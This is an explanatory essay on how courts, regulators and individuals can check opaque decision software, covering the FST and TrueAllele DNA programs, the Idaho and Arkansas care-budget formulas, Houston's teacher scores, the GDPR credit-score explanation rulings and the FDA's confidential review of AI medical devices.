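Suppose a swab holds DNA from a victim and one other person, and the laboratory detects alleles 12, 14, 16 and 17 at one locus. The victim has 12 and 14, so the other person has 16 and 17. The suspect also has 16 and 17. The top of the ratio is the probability of detecting exactly these alleles if the suspect contributed, which is about 1. The bottom is the probability if a random person contributed instead. If 10% of the alleles in the population at this locus are 16s and 20% are 17s, a random person has that pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the ratio is 1 / 0.04 = 25. The software multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so ten loci like this one give about 95 trillion.

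A locus can also count against the prosecution. If the suspect has an allele that the laboratory did not detect, the ratio for that locus may fall well below 1. The program has to estimate the probability that the allele dropped out, and that estimate depends on the model. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, note that even for a laboratory-made sample of known composition, scientists generally recognise no "correct" ratio. A tester can measure how often a program implicates the wrong people, but can't check whether a particular ratio is correct.

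### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

FST was better documented than most software in this field. The laboratory's staff published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and explained it under oath. In a validation study, they compared each of 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people with its known contributors and with 1,246 non-contributors. FST wrongly linked a non-contributor to a mixture in 0.03% of comparisons. As a safeguard, it calculated four ratios, one for each of four ethnic groups' allele frequencies, and the laboratory reported only the lowest. The state's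 forensic science commission approved FST based on this study.

Soon after FST went into service in April 2011, laboratory staff found a problem with its mathematics that could skew results. They took it offline, rewrote parts of the code and had it back in use that summer. Eugene Lien, a manager in the laboratory, described this in an affidavit six years later. The laboratory had done a "performance check" on the new version but had not repeated the full validation study or told the commission. Lien's explanation was that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

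For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the code, even under a protective order, so some defence lawyers in New York built their own version of the program from the published method. According to an account on the website of CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre, the lawyers' version matched FST's answers on many of the validation samples but not on others. The lawyers could not tell whether the fault was in FST or in their own version.

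The defence obtained the code in the case of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in the Bronx apartment where he was staying. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code, and the defence gave it to Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm. He wrote that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned". A protective order kept the details secret until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request.

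Adams had found a function that none of the publications or testimony mentioned. For each locus, it adds up the population frequencies of the detected alleles. If the total reaches 97% in any of the four ethnic groups, the program drops that locus from the calculation without telling the user. The totals should never exceed 100%, but they sometimes did, so the laboratory dropped every locus that came close to 100%.

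A locus like this is uninformative about most people, because nearly everyone's alleles are among those detected. But at the 97% threshold, about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²) have at least one allele missing from the sample, and for them the locus is evidence that they did not contribute. If the locus had a ratio of 0.1 for one of these people, removing it multiplies their total ratio by ten. A reported ratio of 30 then becomes 300, which moves it from "moderate" to "strong" support on the laboratory's verbal scale.

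Reading the code could not show how often this happened. Matthews and colleagues, who include Adams, ran the released program on the laboratory's own validation samples, once with the function switched on and once with it off. It removed data in 104 of the 439 mixtures. They compared every mixture with its known contributors, and then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. Their tables give these counts, based on the lowest of the four ratios:

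| | Known contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Verbal label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Ratio pointed the wrong way, function off | 255 | 23 |
| Ratio pointed the wrong way, function on | 257 | 23 |

Matthews and colleagues conclude from a plot of all four ratios that the function skewed results towards falsely including innocent people. The table, which uses the ratio the laboratory would have reported, doesn't support this. FST falsely included non-contributors 23 times with or without the function, and more labels moved in the defendant's favour than against. *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* (2020), based on a near clone of FST, also found mixed effects. In three-person mixtures, dropping a locus favoured the defendant on average when the laboratory had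 detected six alleles there, and worked against the defendant when it had detected five.

The average effect was therefore small, but Matthews and colleagues found that the function turned a correct exclusion into a false inclusion in five comparisons involving four people. A defendant in that position could not have learned of it from any document.

The laboratory stood by FST and dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. It also said the state's oversight commission had "intensively reviewed and approved" its methods, according to The Columbian's *Once-hailed DNA testing techniques now under fire*. That approval is weak support for the program used in most of these cases, because it covered the version before the change. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on FST's reliability before admitting its results, but found the error harmless (New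 York Appellate Digest, 2020).

### TrueAllele: test results or source code

TrueAllele is a commercial program for the same task, sold by Cybergenetics of Pittsburgh. By the company's count, courts in 14 states had admitted its results by March 2021, and defence teams had tried and failed 20 times to get the source code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

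Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, argues that nobody needs the code to judge whether the program is reliable. The code has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, and he estimates that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it. In his view, testers learn more by running the program on samples whose contributors they know and counting its mistakes. The company publishes its mathematical method, explains its results to opposing experts and lets them try the program on their own data.

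In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal reversed an order to disclose the source code of TrueAllele, Cybergenetics' DNA-matching software. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977, and his lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him. One laboratory reported that the matching profile would occur in about 1 in 10,000 African Americans, while Cybergenetics reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. The trial judge ordered the company to disclose the code under a protective order and excluded the TrueAllele results when it did not. The appeal judges noted that Chubbs already had the manuals, patents and published articles, and that his expert had asserted that the code was essential without explaining how he would use it.

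The gap between the two figures does not prove that TrueAllele made a mistake. Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) list the results of nine methods on the Chubbs data, ranging from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, gave a ratio about 66 times lower than TrueAllele's. The methods make different assumptions and use different amounts of the data, so two programs can disagree widely even if both work as designed. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

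The California court's test is hard to pass when the problem is undocumented. No defendant in New York could have explained in advance why he needed to see a function he did not know existed.

The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court took this point seriously in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Pickett was accused of a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and TrueAllele had linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. Adams, again the defence expert, submitted a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why. The judges ordered the prosecution to disclose the code under a protective order, along with records of the program's testing, bugs and changes.

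The judges had three main objections to relying on validation studies. Cybergenetics and police laboratories had carried out all 36, and Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones and advised on the seventh. None of the studies had tested whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen other courts had refused to order disclosure, but many had followed the first one, a pattern the judges called a "house of cards". Upturn, an advocacy group, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study, a problem already seen with FST.

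The defence had cited coding errors in STRmix as proof that experts must read code. Prosecutors made the good point that testing had revealed those errors first. The judges accepted this but answered that code review had been crucial in FST's case. They overstated that case somewhat, writing that FST had featured in "thousands" of prosecutions and "had to be eliminated" because of the review. New York had already begun replacing FST with STRmix in late 2016, around the time Caproni ordered disclosure.

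The two sides in Pickett had also argued about what a review should involve. Cybergenetics had offered to show the code on its own computer, under video surveillance, to an expert who could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million for any breach. Adams objected that he could not compile or run the program under those terms. The FST experiment supports his objection, since Matthews and colleagues could measure the hidden function's effect only by running the code.

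Three weeks after the Pickett ruling, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania followed it in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). Ellis faced a gun charge, and TrueAllele had given a ratio of 21.4 trillion for his DNA on the weapon. Ambrose ordered Cybergenetics to produce the program's code under a protective order. Defence experts examined it, but Ellis pleaded guilty and they never published any findings.

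One of those experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, another defendant in a Pennsylvania gun case, but did not name any specific defect in TrueAllele. This is only weak evidence that the review in Ellis had found no major defect, because the protective order still bound the expert and he had wanted more access than he got. Anderson's lawyers never asked the court to release the expert from the order.

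Anderson lost his appeal in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors could use TrueAllele's results without disclosing its code. The defence could have tested the program because it had the published algorithm, a log of code changes, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it. Cybergenetics had also run five other programs on the same data. Bove describes their ratios as similar to TrueAllele's, but *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article by TrueAllele's developer, gives a range from thousands to trillions.

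The ruling's standard for admitting a method is deliberately low. The method only has to be "reliable enough" for a jury to hear about it, and the defence can challenge it at trial. The judges did not have to decide whether TrueAllele's code matches its description.

They also accepted an estimate that the chance of a false match in Anderson's case was about 1 in 146 trillion. Nobody can measure a rate that low. Even if 27,000 test profiles had produced no false matches, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 9,000. The smaller figure relies on a mathematical result: if a program calculates likelihood ratios correctly, the chance that a random non-contributor gets a ratio of *x* or more is at most 1/*x*. A ratio in the trillions therefore implies a false-match rate of at most one in a trillion. But this assumes that the program's calculations and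 model are right, which Anderson disputed.

In their declaration in the Ellis case, Adams and Matthews (2021) distinguish laboratory validation from checking software. A laboratory can show that a method works well on typical samples without establishing that the program follows its specification in every case. The history of FST partly supports Perlin too. If the laboratory had repeated its own validation study after the 2011 change and compared the results, it would have seen labels change in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons with known contributors. The lawyers who rebuilt the program noticed a discrepancy without any code, but they could find the cause only by examining the code. An overseer who cannot get the code should at least ask which version the developer validated and what has changed since.

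### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

In 2011 some adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho found that the state had sharply cut their Medicaid budgets, which pay for help with daily life. An assessor had filled in a questionnaire about each person, and a formula had turned the answers into a budget. The recipients could see the answers and the budget, but the state called the formula a trade secret. They brought a class action, K.W. v. Armstrong, and the federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

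The problem lay in how the state had built the formula. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, who represented the recipients, said in a 2017 interview that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of their records before building it, because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. Experts for the recipients also found serious statistical flaws. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the resulting budgets in the programme, which had about 4,000 participants, were too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. The state's computers may have applied the formula perfectly, so reading the code alone would not have revealed the problem. The experts also needed to know what data the state had used to build it.

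Arkansas had the opposite problem. The method was recognised, but the state's software did not follow it. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then began using an algorithm instead, designed by interRAI, an international network of researchers. A nurse still asked the questions, but the software sorted each person into a group that determined their hours. Many people lost hours, including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the state.

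The lawsuit revealed errors that the state had missed. As Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018, a software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on the algorithm in 2017 because officials had probably not given the public proper notice of the new rule, not because of these errors.

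The diabetes error shows that a list of inputs doesn't establish how a program uses them. An agency can truthfully state that its assessment includes a question about diabetes while the installed program gives the answer no weight. A recipient who checks every answer on the form, as the Wisconsin court told Loomis he could do, will find nothing wrong. To discover the error, someone must either read the program or calculate the hours by hand from the published method and compare them with the state's figure. Recalculation takes much less work, but it requires a complete description of the method, including the weights and the rules for unusual cases.

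### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district scored teachers with EVAAS, a system that estimates how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results, and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The district employed more than 10,000 teachers, but only those who taught tested subjects received scores. Teachers received their own scores and a general explanation of the method, but SAS, the company that owns EVAAS, kept the equations and code as trade secrets.

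The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let its due-process claim go ahead. He was concerned that nobody outside SAS could find out whether a score was wrong, though the union had not proved that any particular score was. The union's expert could not replicate the scores with the limited access he received, and the district did not check them. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct one, because that would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

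Because the scores depend on one another, even a teacher who has the full equations could not recalculate her own score from her pupils' results. She would also need data about everyone else's pupils, which she has no right to see. An auditor appointed by the court or the district could do the calculation for her. The case was settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that nobody could verify.

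## The Austrian credit score explained without its formula

In the American cases, people had to sue to find out how a program worked, and each court decided how much they could see. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), instead gives people a general right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires, in a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

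### A very good score and a refusal

A mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit agency, had rated her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

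D&B had told CK very little. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it had sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good, and had stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

CK could see without technical knowledge that this did not fit the refusal, but she could not find out why. D&B might have sent the operator a different score, calculated differently. The operator might have wanted an even better score than hers. Somebody might have used wrong data, or the statement about equal weighting might have been false. She needed to know which it was to decide what to complain about, and to whom.

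In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the GDPR. D&B sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the city before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
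- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had given her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (all ages from 25 to 34, for instance)

With these, CK could have recalculated her score. A matching result alone would not have proved the formula genuine, because many formulas can produce the same number. The expert therefore also asked for a list of scores that D&B had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, all of which an invented formula would also have had to fit.

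Such a check could require other people's data, so the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether CK's right covered that data. The Vienna court warned that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information and nobody could tell.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let the person tell which of their data the system used. A company cannot excuse itself by saying its system is complicated. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and the judges reasoned that nobody can do so properly without understanding the reasons for it.

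The Court thought that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough, because most people could not understand either well enough to object to the decision.

The Vienna expert wanted CK to be able to verify D&B's account, while the Court wanted her to be able to argue with it. A plain-language explanation is much harder to test against data than a formula. An invented explanation would break the law because it would not describe what the company "actually applied", but the judgment does not entitle CK to the list of scores that could show an explanation was invented.

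Because she had noticed the mismatch, she was entitled to see the profile D&B had prepared for the operator, if D&B had withheld it. D&B also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the "equal weighting" score.

### Explaining a score by changing the inputs

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, an agency scores people from 0 to 100, and a phone company requires at least 60. Anna gets 41. The agency tells her that it rates her from 0 to 100 on each of four factors (payment record, time at her address, age and recent credit applications) and takes the average, so that all four have equal weight. It adds this table:

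| If this had been different | Score | Enough for the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid bill on record, instead of one | 72 | Yes |
| Five years at her address, instead of one | 52 | No |
| Aged 45, instead of 25 | 49 | No |
| No credit applications in the past year, instead of three | 41 | No |

Anna can use it to test several claims:

- *The facts about her.* If she never left a bill unpaid, she can show both that the record is wrong and that the mistake cost her the contract. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a wrong answer in his COMPAS questionnaire, could show only that there was a mistake.
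- *The reason for the refusal.* If the phone company tells her that it turned her down because of her age, the table contradicts it, since she would have failed at 45 too.
- *The weights.* In an average of four ratings, one factor can move the score by at most 25 points. The unpaid bill moves it by 31. Either the weights are not equal or the bill counts under more than one factor.
- *A prediction.* Once the bill drops off her record, she can ask for a new score and compare it with 72.

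The last test is weaker than it looks, because other things about Anna will have changed by then. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who acts on such an explanation and is two years older by the time she finishes. She assumes the explanation still holds, but with a complex model it may not.

The table also changes only one fact at a time. If Anna were 45 and had lived at her address for five years, an agency that adds up the two effects would give her 41 + 11 + 8 = 60, which is just enough. An agency that counts only the larger effect would give her 52. Both formulas fit the table. She also can't conclude from the last row that credit applications don't matter, since a fourth application might push her into a worse interval.

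The bigger problem is that the agency wrote the table, and Anna cannot check it against the program. She would need query access to enter a clean payment record and see whether the program returns 72. Without it, she can catch the agency if it contradicts itself, as it did over the weights, but not if it invents a consistent table.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as having enough information to demand that somebody revoke the decision. Anna has enough information if the unpaid bill is an error, but much less if she objects that the score predicts badly for people like her.

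### Who sees the trade secret

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information about their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should still learn something. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data.

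The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, and the material may go no further than them. An American protective order, by contrast, lets the other side's lawyers read such material. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci calls for similar confidential procedures in the EU's AI Act.

The individual and the authority can therefore check quite different things:

| Question | Person with an explanation | Authority with the formula and other people's scores |
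|---|---|---|
| Are the facts about this person right? | Yes, she knows them best | Only with her help |
| Does the explanation fit the decision? | Partly, by looking for contradictions | Yes, if it also knows how the lender used the score |
| Did the program work as the company explained? | No | Yes, by recalculating the scores |
| Do some groups get worse scores? | No | Yes, if it also knows who belongs to which group |
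| Does the score predict who will pay? | No | No, it would also need outcome records |

The authority has the legal power to check the company's explanation against the formula, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work. But the CJEU did not require it to. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority that receives secret material must also verify that the company's explanation is accurate. The CJEU answered only that the authority must weigh the interests. An authority could follow the judgment by ruling that a formula is secret and approving a plain-language summary, without comparing the two.

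### How authorities and courts have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably no longer be enough, and that each answer must address the individual's own case. Agencies that claim a trade secret may have to hand over the material, and the authority can fine those that do not explain or cooperate.

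An Austrian ruling in May 2025 showed how much can depend on a court pressing for answers. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency had told a man it made no automated decisions and had no specific scoring data about him. The proceedings revealed that the agency had sent other companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, rating his creditworthiness "very good". The agency also claimed trade secrets but never submitted them for assessment, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

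People also have to know an automated decision was made before they can ask about it. In a ruling published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the Austrian authority found that an energy supplier had not told a customer that it used automated decision-making, even when he asked.

Courts have since limited who can claim an explanation. In 2023 the CJEU had ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or shop relies on it heavily. One Austrian agency complained that it would now owe explanations whenever its score might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), sided with the agency, ruling that the mere possibility was not enough. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, but the lower court had never established whether the company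 then decided anything about him.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. One claimant had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over twelve months. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank. SCHUFA did not explain the difference, so he, like CK, knew that something needed explaining but could not tell what had caused it.

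The German judges held that the man can demand an explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in a decision that harmed him. A customer can rarely prove what went on inside a bank, so the judges made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score and a refusal soon followed, courts will presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data, how it weighted the types, and why scores differ as widely as this man's did.

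SCHUFA objected that explaining its weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges rejected this as a general excuse. SCHUFA still won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the easier proof but calls the ruling a grave mistake overall. In her view, it turns a right that should let citizens question a scoring system before it excludes them into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. In practice, this hurts people who want to put things right before they apply for a loan or a flat, because they can correct a wrong entry in their data but cannot insist on learning how much it affects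 their score.

According to slides by Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's six industry scores use more than 250 criteria, over 100 of them partly hard to explain. Credit agencies can reasonably complain that nobody can describe 250 criteria both concisely and completely, so an agency that follows the CJEU's instructions has to leave most of them out. In spring 2026, SCHUFA began replacing these scores with one that uses twelve criteria, few enough for a short explanation to cover them all. The CJEU rulings may not be the reason for the change, since SCHUFA says it started working on transparency in 2022, before the rulings.

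Even a complete explanation of a score would not tell people whether it is accurate. The German judges held that the GDPR gives no right to information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model. Someone in Anna's position can learn that an unpaid bill lowered her score by 31 points, but not whether people with one unpaid bill are that much less likely to pay for their phones.

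## The FDA's confidential review of AI medical devices

American law puts accuracy first for medical devices, whereas the GDPR does not make credit agencies show customers that their scores are accurate. Before a company can sell software that looks for disease in X-rays or eye photographs, it usually has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective. It does this with a confidential file, and the public gets a much shorter summary once the FDA agrees.

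### What the maker submits

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product doesn't have to use AI. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that 510(k) does not require makers to test a product on new patients, so many AI devices go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation.

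Two FDA guidance documents describe the file. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) covers all medical software, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) adds the information FDA wants about AI. The AI guidance is still a draft, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has made finalising it a priority for the year from October 2026. Neither document is binding, but a company that doesn't follow them has to satisfy FDA some other way.

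Suppose a company has built software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company starts by defining the intended use: which patients the software is for, who reads its output, and what happens next. The intended use determines what evidence the company needs. A mistake causes a delay if the software only moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue, but it can kill a patient if the software makes the diagnosis.

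The company then describes the model's architecture and inputs, how it trained the model and how it chose the threshold for raising an alert. Under the draft, this description should "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model", a standard that very few published model cards would come close to meeting.

The company describes its data in just as much detail. It names the hospitals that supplied the X-rays, gives the dates, and explains who labelled the images, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. FDA generally wants the test images to come from different hospitals than the training images, and it suggests that three or more American sites in different regions may be appropriate. In one of its examples of why this matters, photographs of melanomas tend to include a ruler and photographs of harmless moles do not. A model trained on them can learn to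 look for rulers, and it will then do well on any test set with the same flaw.

The company submits its test results with the study plan, which includes a pass mark set in advance, and an account of every patient enrolled. It breaks the results down by age, sex, race, hospital and equipment. It must also explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell. Under a similar rule, the state commission that approved an earlier version of New York's DNA software would have learned of the 2011 change.

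The hazard analysis is a list of things that could go wrong, each linked to a safeguard and a test. For the lung software, one hazard might be that it misses a collapsed lung because the image is upside down. The safeguard would be a requirement that the software detect upside-down images and alert the radiologist, and the test would give results for 200 such images. FDA prefers makers to remove a hazard through design, then to add automatic safeguards, and to rely on written warnings only as a last resort. When makers can't estimate how likely a software failure is, which is often, FDA advises them to assume it will happen. Makers also have to list known bugs they haven't fixed.

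Finally, the company may describe changes it has not made yet. Makers often want to retrain a model on new data after it goes on sale, which could require a new submission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get such changes approved in advance. The FDA cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so it reviews the maker's procedure for retraining the model, testing the new version and deciding whether to release it.

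### Code and weights

FDA does not routinely require source code, which is not among the ten kinds of document listed in the 2023 guidance. For software that is unlikely to cause death or serious injury, FDA does not require the detailed design specification either, although it can request more during a review.

It is less clear whether FDA expects makers to submit a model's weights. The draft AI guidance includes "model parameters" among the things a maker should explain. In machine learning this phrase normally means the weights, so a maker who read it literally would submit them. But the phrase appears in a list of descriptions, next to the model's architecture and features, and a practitioner could train an "equivalent" model from a good description without the original weights. FDA could clarify this with one sentence in the final version.

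The ten documents also do not include a working copy of the software, so for a typical AI device the FDA has an extensive confidential file but cannot test the software on its own inputs. Reviewers mostly judge tests that the maker ran on data the maker chose. The FDA goes further with new drugs, where its statisticians reanalyse trial data at the level of individual patients.

### What the law keeps secret

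Several laws protect the file's confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the statute that governs FDA also bans staff from revealing secret methods they learn about through their work. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

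In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. Courts had generally required a company to show that releasing the information would cause it substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the justices held that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A company that never publishes its test data can meet that standard without showing that a competitor could use the data.

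After clearing a device, FDA publishes a summary on its website. For a 510(k) device, the maker writes the summary, which leaves out trade secrets and must explain why FDA found the device equivalent to an older one. Instead of providing a summary, the maker can promise to send its safety and effectiveness information, also without trade secrets, to anyone who asks. FDA writes the summaries for De Novo devices itself, and they tend to be fuller.

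Under the draft AI guidance, the public summary would also include the type of model, the size and source of the data sets, their patient demographics, how the maker kept test data separate from training data, and how it will update the model.

### An eye-screening device, claim by claim

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI device that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. The maker had enrolled 900 people with diabetes in a trial at ten primary-care sites, and an independent reading centre examined more detailed images to establish who had the disease. Among the 819 people in the main analysis, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

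The device went through the FDA's De Novo pathway, so its public summary is better than most. The table shows what a reader can do with the main claims.

| Claim | What a reader can check | What would take more access |
|---|---|---|
| The device is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease | Whether a clinic uses it on anyone else | Very little |
| It works with one model of camera | Which camera a clinic has | How accuracy changes with another camera |
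| It detects 87.4% of cases and clears 89.5% of people without the disease | The arithmetic, and what these rates imply elsewhere | Whether each patient's result is correct |
| The people in the trial resemble future patients | Their demographics, compared with a clinic's own | Whether the 81 people left out were harder to diagnose |
| The maker has controlled the main risks, such as missed disease | Whether the list omits an obvious risk | Whether the safeguards work |

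The accuracy figures are the most useful part of the summary. About 24% of the people in the trial had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct (173 of 238). In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 48% of positive results correct. A doctor who knows nothing about the model can work this out from the summary and explain to patients that a positive result is a reason to see a specialist.

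The reader still has to trust the counts. The company's scientists also published the trial in a journal, with slightly different rates, 87.2% and 90.7%, because they had adjusted for recruiting extra people at high risk. Two consistent accounts are reassuring, but both depend on the same trial records, which the FDA can demand and a doctor cannot.

### What other summaries leave out

Most public summaries allow much less checking than this one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023. The summaries omitted the demographics of the study population for 95.5% of the devices, an assessment of bias for 91.3%, and the size of the training set for 53.3%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined the public records of 903 devices and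 found a clinical performance study for 55.9%. The records for another 24.1% stated that the maker had not done one.

Reporting seems to be improving slowly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of summaries, and fewer than a fifth included complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the two rates in the IDx-DR example. Only 16.7% of the devices had a reported plan for future changes.

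These studies measured what manufacturers published, and the confidential files may contain more, as *Benefit-Risk Reporting* acknowledges. Because nearly all summaries omit demographic data, its absence doesn't indicate that a particular device is bad.

Most of the gaps probably exist because the FDA has not insisted that makers publish the missing facts, and makers have little to gain by volunteering them. Trade secrecy does not explain most of the gaps, since a competitor would learn little from the average age of the patients in a test or the number of cancers that a program missed. Such facts are not trade secrets in any ordinary sense, so the FDA already has the legal means to get them published.

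### Recalls

Recalls show how often devices had problems after going on sale. *Early Recalls* matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, which used an older sample, counted 113 recalls of 40 devices (5.8%).

Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls, and so did devices from publicly traded companies. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They had roughly eight times as many recalls per device as other makers.

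The data cannot establish that clinical validation prevents recalls or that pressure from shareholders causes them, though either may be true. Large companies probably sell more copies of each device, so more hospitals could notice a fault. These companies may also have better systems for collecting complaints. A device can count several times, so one product with repeated problems can shift the totals. Makers that skip validation may cut corners elsewhere too, in which case requiring a trial would fix only part of the problem.

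A recall may also have nothing to do with the AI. The categories in *Early Recalls* include physical and biochemical hazards, and a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because of a loose part. Conversely, an AI program that misses slightly too many tumours in one group of patients may never be recalled, because no single hospital sees enough cases to notice.

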